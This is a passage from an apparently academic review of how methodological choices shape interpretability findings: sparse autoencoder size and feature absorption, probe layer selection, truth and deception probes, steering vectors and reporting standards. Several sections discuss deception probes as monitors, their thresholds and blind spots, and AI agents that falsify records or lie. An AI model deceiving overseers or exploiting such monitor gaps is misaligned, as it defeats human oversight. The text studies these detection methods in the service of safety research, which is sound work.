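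To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had similar information, which the reconstruction now includes twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

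By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, or 43%, had no counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues chose the cut-off after exploring the data, and used 0.4 for Gemma. A higher cut-off would make more features count as new. But the smaller dictionary also did considerably worse on text where these features were active, so the cut-off alone does not explain the missing information.

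Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The first doubling of dictionary size reduced the error by 18% and the last still reduced it by 6%, so no size in this range looks like a natural place to stop.

To test whether features can be broken down into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each original feature. For example, it described a feature for Albert Einstein using features for science, famous people, Germany and others. Its features resembled those of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, which suggests that some features in large dictionaries are combinations of features in small ones.

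The evidence that features are not atomic is good but incomplete. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so much of their content did not break down this way. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the labels of the building blocks and asked which of five features they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the four wrong options were random features, which made the test fairly easy.

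A particular dictionary size can still be best for a particular purpose. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as long as the activations of a model that outlines structures in medical images. The smallest dictionary had broad features that were harder to interpret, while the largest had split features and many that were almost never active. The paper chose 16 as the best compromise. This is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it gives little evidence of how many concepts the model has.

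### Features with holes in them

Splitting causes little trouble, because an analyst who finds one feature for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l" can combine them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a less visible problem in *A is for Absorption*. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, they found one that seemed to detect words starting with "S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81, but the feature did not activate at all on the word "short".

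The model could still spell "short", so the information had to be elsewhere. Another feature, for the word "short" itself, contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Its alignment with that direction was about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's spelling far more than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" part out of the feature before removing it.

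They call this feature absorption, and it happens because the loss function favors fewer active features. Every time "short" appears, a word starting with "S" appears too, so representing the two separately takes two active features. If the "short" feature includes the "S" direction, one is enough. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only while another one is. Training for longer should therefore not remove absorption, since successful training produces it.

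Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary therefore includes more concepts but leaves more gaps in the general ones, because it has a greater number of specific features that can absorb them. The measured rates depend on cut-offs that Chanin and colleagues set by inspecting the data, though they think their measure produces more false negatives than false positives.

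### How many features should be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0, the average number of features active per input, has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low makes the features worse. Researchers have usually chosen L0 by preference, since fewer active features give simpler descriptions and more give better reconstructions.

In one study, researchers built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained autoencoders with an L0 (the average number of features the autoencoder activates per input) of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder recovered every feature. At 18, it still found many of them but mixed others together. At 5, every feature it learned was a mixture. When L0 is too low for an autoencoder to activate two features that often occur together, it adds some of one to the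 other. It also subtracts some of one from the other when two features rarely occur together, so a feature for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

At an L0 of 5, the mixed-up dictionary had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct one (4.88). An analyst who compares dictionaries by reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity, as many papers do, could therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if L0 is too low, training will move away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

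Nobody knows the true L0 in a real language model, so they looked for indirect signs of it. Mixed features point in more similar directions, so they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of features. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that had to recognise concepts from just a few features also did best when L0 was around 200. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

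These experiments are strong evidence that an L0 can be too low, but weaker evidence for 200 in particular. In the earlier work on spelling, the cleanest first-letter features came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these values as optimal because the results varied from letter to letter, and the two studies used different autoencoder architectures. Still, the best setting seems to depend on the concept the analyst is looking for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that in one dictionary an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

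### Architecture, cut-offs and labels

Autoencoder architectures differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design penalises the total strength of the active features. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, and BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Both did poorly at recognising concepts when L0 was very low. When L0 was high, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK, perhaps because it can adjust each feature's cut-off separately. The effect of the architecture depends on the sparsity setting (L0), and a study that varied only one of the two would miss this.

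*SAEBench* (2025) scores autoencoders on tests such as recognising concepts, removing knowledge from a model and avoiding absorption. Barez and colleagues report that the ranking of architectures changes with the test, and that a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

After training, the analyst must decide when a feature counts as "on". Analysts usually count any value above zero, but a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms and increases misses. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tried cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and then removed features to see how specific the effects were. The results were comparable across cut-offs, dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. This is reassuring but only indirect evidence about language models, also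 because the autoencoders worked on the contributions of the network's units to the output instead of on ordinary activations. No cut-off can fix absorption, because the "starts with S" feature was not active at all on "short".

Researchers often label a feature by giving a language model the passages where the feature is most active and asking for a description. The "starts with S" feature would get that label, because the words that activate it most strongly all start with "S". The label fails only on words that start with "S" but don't activate the feature, and Chanin and colleagues point out that few studies look for such words.

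They also compared two ways of finding the feature for a given letter. One picks the feature whose encoder direction is most similar to a probe for that letter, and the other picks the single feature that best predicts the letter. The two methods gave similar results, so the choice between them mattered little for a concept as well defined as a first letter.

Vaguer concepts are harder to match to features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for Gemma 2 features that show whether a question is answerable. They tested the features on several datasets because the concept can take a different form in each. They report that ordinary probes did better than the features in some comparisons. Researchers should test a feature's label on more than one dataset before relying on it.

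### Results that barely depend on the settings

Some uses of a dictionary are much less sensitive to these choices. *Less is Enough* uses a dictionary's features to generate more varied training data for language models. It tested dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 131,072 and between 10 and 40 active features, and concluded that the method was not highly sensitive to either.

By contrast, *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) had to pick out particular features. It uses them to estimate causal effects from data that include text, where some property of the text may distort the estimates. For properties with two values, such as whether a text is about religion, the method narrowed down the relevant features with a dictionary of either 128 or 32 features. For properties with several categories, it selected nearly all of the 32, so the smaller dictionary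 gave hardly any indication of which features mattered. More sparsity reduced the error of the estimates but made their confidence intervals less trustworthy.

If a feature splits or moves, a method that uses the whole dictionary can still work because other features compensate, but a claim about that one feature may no longer hold.

### One claim under two dictionaries

Suppose two analysts want to know whether GPT-2 small has a feature for the phrase "make sure". The first uses the 768-feature dictionary of Leask and colleagues and finds no such feature. The second uses their 1,536-feature dictionary and finds one for exactly this phrase. The closest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

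Both dictionaries describe the same activations from the same model, but they differ in how much of those activations they can describe. The small dictionary's reconstruction error is 0.48 higher than the large one's on text where the "make sure" feature is inactive, and 0.77 higher where it is active. The first analyst's dictionary leaves the information in the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct, so nobody looking through its list of features would see it.

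The second analyst could give the new direction to the first, who could add it to the activations or remove it and watch what the model does. The result would not depend on which dictionary each analyst had used. An even larger dictionary might split the feature, for example into "make sure that" and "make sure to", or absorb part of it into more specific features. The second analyst's claim that there is one such feature, or that it is active on every "make sure", might therefore also be false.

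### Dictionaries as different resolutions

Analysts who find different features may not be contradicting each other. A small dictionary might have a single feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry, and both descriptions are correct. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, since other decompositions may reconstruct the activations equally well. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

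This reply works well for claims about causes. If adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, that effect doesn't depend on which other features were in the dictionary. But the test shows only that the direction has an effect, and its label may still be wrong. If L0 was too low, the direction may be a mixture of several concepts, and steering with it would change all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with such features. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the direction affects what the label describes and nothing else.

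The reply does not support claims about how many concepts GPT-2 small has, because such a count mainly reflects the chosen dictionary size, which here could have been 768 or 98,304.

Failing to find a feature for a concept shows only that one dictionary, of a certain size and trained on certain text, doesn't have one. The web-text dictionary for Qwen lacked good refusal features, even though the model refused requests. This is the most serious problem for safety, because an auditor who finds no feature for deception may report that the model doesn't represent deception.

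Absorption makes a feature less accurate, rather than coarser or finer. A feature for "words starting with S, except 'short' and whatever else the dictionary has absorbed" is a worse description of what the model represents than a feature for "words starting with S". An analyst who relied on a feature with such gaps to detect dangerous behaviour would miss cases without any warning.

How widely the reply applies also depends on whether models have true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that they do, so they treat a dictionary with the wrong L0 as incorrect. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. The artificial data can't settle whether models have true features, because the experimenters built the true features into the data.

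## Layer, prompts and thresholds in probes and steering

An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents deception can write honest and deceptive examples and look for a direction in the activations that separates them, instead of searching a dictionary of features. She then doesn't have to choose a dictionary size, but the direction she finds depends on her examples.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

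A linear probe for truth takes the activations h for a statement, at one layer and one token, and turns them into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

Here μ is the average of the training activations, and w contains one weight for each number in h. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get a p near 1 and false ones a p near 0. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this version in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and call w the truth direction.

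A steering vector also starts from contrasts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave a model questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour they wanted. They recorded the activations a at layer L once with each answer filled in, and averaged the differences over all questions:

v = average of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

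Here x is the question, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and y₋ is the other answer. To steer the model, they added λ · v to its activations at the same layer. The size of λ sets how strongly the model is steered, and a negative λ pushes it away from the behaviour.

Both methods involve a series of choices:

- the layer;
- the token position, which may be the last token of a statement, an answer token or an average over a whole reply;
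- the training prompts;
- the classifier, for example the logistic regression above or simply the difference between the two groups' averages;
- the alarm threshold, the score above which a probe flags a text;
- the steering strength, λ;
- the measure of success.

The usual measure for probes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance performance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

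### The best of 32 layers

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. Suppose a 32-layer model contains no information about some property, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on the same 100 items, half of them positive. Every probe is guessing, so its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would score about

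50% + 2.07 × 5% ≈ 60%

A single probe that guesses at random would reach 60% accuracy only about 3% of the time, so a researcher who ignored the other 31 layers would probably take the result for a weak but real signal.

Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the activations it receives and all the probes are tested on the same items. If the probe at layer 15 gets an item right, the one at layer 16 probably does too. If the scores of any two layers had a correlation of r, the expected gain from picking the best layer would be multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.9, the best layer would average about 53%. Using one r for every pair is a simplification, since neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones do.

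The researcher can remove the remaining gain by picking the layer on one set of items and reporting its accuracy on a held-out set. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the guessing probe averages 50% again. But splitting the 100 items in half leaves only 50 for the final test, which raises its standard deviation to 7 points. Nested cross-validation makes better use of the data by rotating the items through both roles, without letting any item influence the choice of the layer it tests.

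The error is often small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model, and the best layer's accuracy exceeded that of the properly selected layer by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This may be because the top layers score similarly. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on its measure in the models it tested, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

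The effect can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks that analyze EEG recordings and found that choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the network's output but did worse when the layer was chosen on separate data.

Held-out data corrects a probe's score for the choice of layer, but may not show which layer is best. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether the code it was about to write would work. Over 50 random splits, nested cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 cases, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The reported accuracy is trustworthy, but these results would not support a claim that the model represents correctness at layer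 30 in particular.

### True statements in other words

The choice of training prompts causes bigger problems than the choice of layer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes in LLaMA 30b on statements about animals, cities and other topics, then tested them on scientific facts. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Each score came from the best of ten probes, and picking the best tends to raise scores, so it can't explain the low ones.

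A probe can do well on affirmative statements without detecting whether they are true. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country are associated would get every statement like "The city of Paris is in France" right. The same probe would get every negated statement wrong, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France are still associated.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in the early layers (4 to 10) but recovered in the middle layers.

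The choice of layer can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. But their model was older, and their probes were small neural networks instead of linear ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for a lie detector.

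Poulis and colleagues also showed that the choice of layer can change a claim about how a model represents truth. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues reported two truth directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses for negated ones. They analyzed only layer 12, where each direction explains about a third of the truth-related variance. At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% and the general one about 10%, and by the middle layers the general one dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a transition between layers rather than a general property of the model.

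The text around a statement also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Differently worded questions gave directions closely aligned with each other, so the wording mattered less than whether there was a question.

Harder statements need yet another direction. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. One trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes that could use only a few of the numbers in each activation, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

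Two analysts can also find different directions for the same task. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) looked for directions that separate deceptive from honest arguments, removing each one from the activations before searching for the next. They found about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that its direction is the only one that works. Similarly, a circuit can be faithful without being unique.

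### The prompts behind a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential deception probe in 2025. They placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would have to rely on the model's intention, not on whether the statement was true.

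Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B with different settings, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each setting explained.

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
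| Token positions | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The figures depend on which options Natarajan and colleagues included. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, leaving out the early layers where truth probes had gone wrong. Their instructions varied far more, with 57 pairs covering deception from white lies to forgery, and seven control pairs about harmless behaviour such as joking. Any controls among the 2,000 probes would have raised the share explained by the instructions. The table is good evidence that the instructions matter a great deal, but weak evidence that the layer does not.

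The original pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets, and the pair that did best on separate validation data reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, but this has the same flaw as choosing the best layer on test data. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half and picked the best of 16 pairs on one half. The winning pair also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between pairs are partly real.

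von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, the true answers came from the model as an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the model in character. A probe could pass this test by detecting the character description in the prompt. In the second test, both answers followed the same character description.

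The third test checked whether the probe ranked a correct answer that broke the prompt's instructions above an incorrect one that followed them. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
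| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Five of the six older probes in the table have similar AUROCs in the first test, from 0.86 to 0.94. In the second test, they range from 0.33 to 0.90. All six fail the third test, which suggests that they partly detect whether the model is following its instructions.

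The new probe's training data included questions where the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the obedient answer was the false one. Its perfect score in the third test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The score of 0.976 in the second test is more impressive, because the training data contained no such characters.

Whether the older probes failed also depends on what they are supposed to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this definition, but it might correctly identify whether the character is sincere.

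### Where to set the alarm

An AUROC summarises how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor needs a threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, tested a falsification probe on records of Gemini models at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the records with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

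These numbers are compatible because the AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Few people would run a monitor at a false-alarm rate above 1%, but the range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A probe can therefore miss nearly everything in that range and still have an AUROC close to 1.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate may be too high, since it applies to each turn. If a monitor flagged a record whenever any turn passed the threshold, and false alarms were independent, an honest record of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.98²⁰). At 1% per turn, the chance would be 18%.

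The *AgentDecept* probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini records. The result therefore shows that one model's activations can reveal deception in another model's text, but it provides little evidence about what happens inside a model while it deceives.

A threshold also depends on the text used to set it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set the threshold of a probe for memorised text so that it would flag 10% of a general collection of text. The same threshold flagged 3.8% of answers containing many numbers and 12.7% of chat instructions. A developer who sets a deception probe's threshold on ordinary conversations might likewise get many more alarms than planned on fiction. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe with the original instructions flagged many harmless examples of fiction.

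### Steering some inputs the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the logit difference between the desired answer and the other one at seven steering strengths (λ from −1.5 to 1.5), and fitted a straight line to these differences. The slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

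For several datasets, nearly half of the individual questions had negative slopes, which an average can hide. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average effect is still +0.8, and the vector would look effective in a paper that reported only the average.

Some of the variation came from the format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the desired answer was (A) or (B) so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a letter. Even so, the model was easier to steer towards (B) in some datasets and towards (A) in others. They chose the layer on a validation set, and the best layer was so consistent across datasets that they used a single one for each of their two models.

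Steering vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work when the system or user prompt changed, with rank correlations across datasets of 0.89 for Llama-2-7b and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b. They transferred less well when the new prompt changed how the model behaved without steering. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

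Changing the training prompts has not made steering vectors reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, though the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way whichever type of prompt produced the vector. An analyst who looked only at average effects would think the seven vectors interchangeable, but comparing their directions might suggest that they represent different concepts.

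Steering strength is hard to compare between studies because λ multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the prompts. A λ of 1 with one vector can change the activations more than a λ of 3 with another. Researchers who try many strengths and report the best one have the same selection problem as with the choice among 32 layers. Tan and colleagues avoided this by using the slope of a line fitted across all seven strengths, although a straight line is a poor summary if the effect levels off or reverses.

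### What a held-out set can't catch

A held-out set shows whether a result came from luck, such as a lucky layer, steering strength or sample of training items, but it stops doing so if people keep using it to make choices. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 competition in which 19 teams built lie detectors and compared their scores on a shared validation leaderboard. The top score on such a leaderboard is partly luck for the same reason that the best score among 32 layers is, so a fair estimate needs data that nobody has used to choose anything.

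If the held-out items come from the same template as the training items, the test also can't show what the probe detects. In both sets, a plain statement that a city is in a country is true exactly when the two are associated. A probe for either truth or association would score close to 100% on both sets, and adding more statements of the same form wouldn't distinguish truth from association. The researcher needs items that are false despite the association or true without it, such as negated statements.

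Comparison with an untrained network can also show whether a layer's advantage comes from training. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, a middle layer still beat the output in 11 comparisons after proper selection, by as much as 0.202. But where the advantage was largest, an untrained copy of the network showed the same pattern, so that advantage came from the network's design.

Intervention tests whether the model uses a direction. If adding the direction changes the model's answers and adding a random one of the same length doesn't, the direction is not merely correlated with the property. Tan and colleagues found the bias towards (A) or (B) this way, even though their training data were balanced. But interventions can also have the template problem, since a vector tested only on multiple-choice questions may depend on that format.

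Detectors tend to have more trouble with new kinds of data. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

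Each new test covers only the confounders people have thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect in all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confounders, including the one on obedience. But its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description.

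## Which choices interpretability papers report

Most of the effects described so far came to light because somebody went back and varied a setting. A reader who has only the original paper depends on what its authors wrote down, and they can leave out three kinds of thing:

- An unstated setting is one the authors never give. For example, they write that they ablated all other edges, but not what value they put in their place.
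- An untested setting is one they give but never vary, so nobody can tell whether another value would have changed the result.
- An unreported alternative is an analysis they ran and did not mention.

A careful reader can spot settings that a paper leaves unstated or untested, but not alternatives that the team tried and didn't report. A paper that describes one analysis reads the same whether the team tried one or twelve. Carp gives the example of a researcher who finds an effect only when the model includes head motion, and describes only that analysis.

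Outsiders can catch this if they can compare the paper with a second document, such as the original plan, which is sometimes available for clinical trials. Carp cites reviews which found that many trials had changed their outcome measures or other settings before publication, and that the changes tended to make the results look more significant.

### Methods sections in brain imaging

*Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) gave brain researchers a reporting checklist and warned that studies were becoming too complex to describe in full. In 2012, Carp published a survey of what papers reported, which Jarrett (2012) summarises in *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail*. Carp drew 241 papers at random from 1,392 open-access fMRI papers from 2007 to 2011 and checked them, including their supplements, for 179 methodological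 decisions.

- Over a third did not describe the number of trials, their length and the gaps between them.
- Fewer than half reported how many participants the researchers had excluded, or why.
- Only 21.6% gave their criteria for discarding data because of head movement.
- 59% reported a formal correction for multiple comparisons, but nearly a third of these did not name the method.

In only about 40% of the papers, therefore, could a reader find out how the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. Carp thought the researchers were following the norms of their field, which did not require more detail, and he did not suspect dishonesty.

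Some of the settings that papers reported are hard to believe. The cut-offs for the filter that removes slow drifts ranged from 0.33 to 750 seconds. A scanner takes an image only every few seconds, so a filter that removed everything slower than 0.33 seconds would leave practically nothing. That value was probably mistyped or given in a different unit.

Reporting evidently remained incomplete after the 2008 checklist. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* compared 100 articles from 2010 and 2011 with 83 items adapted from that checklist, and the median article reported 51% of the items. Nearly all the articles (97%) described their group model, but none gave effect sizes for negative findings. Without effect sizes, readers can't tell whether a region did not respond or responded just below the threshold. This distinction mattered a great deal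 in NARPS.

In 2016 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping produced a much longer list, known as COBIDAS after the committee's initials. *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016) gives over 100 items in seven areas, from experimental design to data sharing. The committee posted a draft for comment, revised it and put it to the organisation's members, who approved it with 96% of the vote. The committee asks authors to consider whether a colleague given the paper could prepare the same stimuli, process the data in a similar way and fit the same models.

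Many of the items are about phrases that sound complete but leave out necessary details. For instance, "5% cluster wise inference" leaves out both the cut-off used to form the clusters and the kind of correction. Authors should also give the order of the preprocessing steps and the exact version of their software, since two versions of one program can produce different results. Researchers who build a network of brain connections by thresholding should state how they did it and consider how sensitive the results are to the threshold, an item that could apply to circuits almost unchanged.

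COBIDAS deals mostly with unstated settings, but Nichols and colleagues also ask researchers to report every region and condition they examined, which would reveal alternatives otherwise left out of the paper. Nobody can tell from the paper alone whether the list is complete, so this item relies on the researchers' honesty.

It is unclear how much COBIDAS has helped. *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* reviewed 128 studies in which people learned to control their own brain activity while watching a live display of it, and concluded that many of the studies' methods had probably gone unreported. Some of the studies may be older than COBIDAS, so the review is a weak test of the guidelines.

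### Reporting in two circuit papers

Researchers who have commented on reporting in interpretability give informed but general impressions, rather than counts of how many papers leave out, say, the threshold. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit researchers rarely report uncertainty or stability. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one moment in training).

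According to Biderman and colleagues, interpretability papers usually don't test whether their findings depend on the choice of model. They cite a study that followed circuits across training and model sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, but the neurons involved fluctuated considerably. A claim about what a particular neuron does may therefore hold for only one checkpoint, while a more general description of the mechanism holds for others too.

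The table applies a count like Carp's to two circuit papers, one that explains a behaviour and one that tests how stable such explanations are. The two papers are only an illustration and can't represent the field.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Méloux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | stated: 15 templates with random names, places and objects | varied: resampled, newly generated and paraphrased |
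| Layer | not applicable: the search covers all layers | not applicable: the search covers all layers |
| Token position | stated: each unit of the circuit is a head at one position | varied in part: averages taken with and without regard to position |
| Replacement value | varied in part: average used, zero tried and rejected | varied: corrupted prompt, averages and several strengths of noise |
| Metric | stated: logit difference for the search, with the probability of the correct name also given for the full model | stated: one metric for each task |
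| Threshold | described in words for the name movers: heads with a "large" effect | varied: the way of pruning edges |
| Dictionary settings | not applicable | not applicable |

Wang and colleagues report in a single sentence that they tried zero as a replacement value and rejected it because the results were noisy. They don't report which heads zero ablation would have picked out, so the setting is only partly tested.

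They also explain what they mean by mean ablation. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own prompts would still have contained useful information, such as the fact that one name appears twice. They took a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Like "5% cluster wise inference", the phrase "we used mean ablation" does not give a second team enough detail to repeat the analysis.

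"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports, and partly tests, its choice to restrict the circuit to attention heads. Removing any single MLP except the first left the model doing well at the task, but removing all the MLPs after the first made it fail. This implies that the circuit's 26 heads depend on MLPs that the circuit does not explain.

Méloux and colleagues used the default settings of a software library unless they stated otherwise. Reporting settings this way is common and saves space, but readers have to look up the values in the software, and if its developers later change a default, the same description will refer to a different analysis. The paper studies sensitivity to settings but could not test all of them. It used one customary metric for each task, although Zhang and Nanda had shown that the choice of metric can determine which heads a researcher detects.

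### Publishing code and varying the settings

Publishing the code is the best way to disclose settings that a paper doesn't state, because the code has to contain every setting used in the final run. That includes ones few authors would think to describe, such as whether they averaged over prompts before or after calculating a percentage. Wang and colleagues published their code. Researchers also need to name the exact version of each library they used.

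Published code doesn't show what results other settings would have given, or which analyses the researchers deleted before publication. It also records decisions without their reasons, so a reader may not be able to tell a deliberate choice from an accident.

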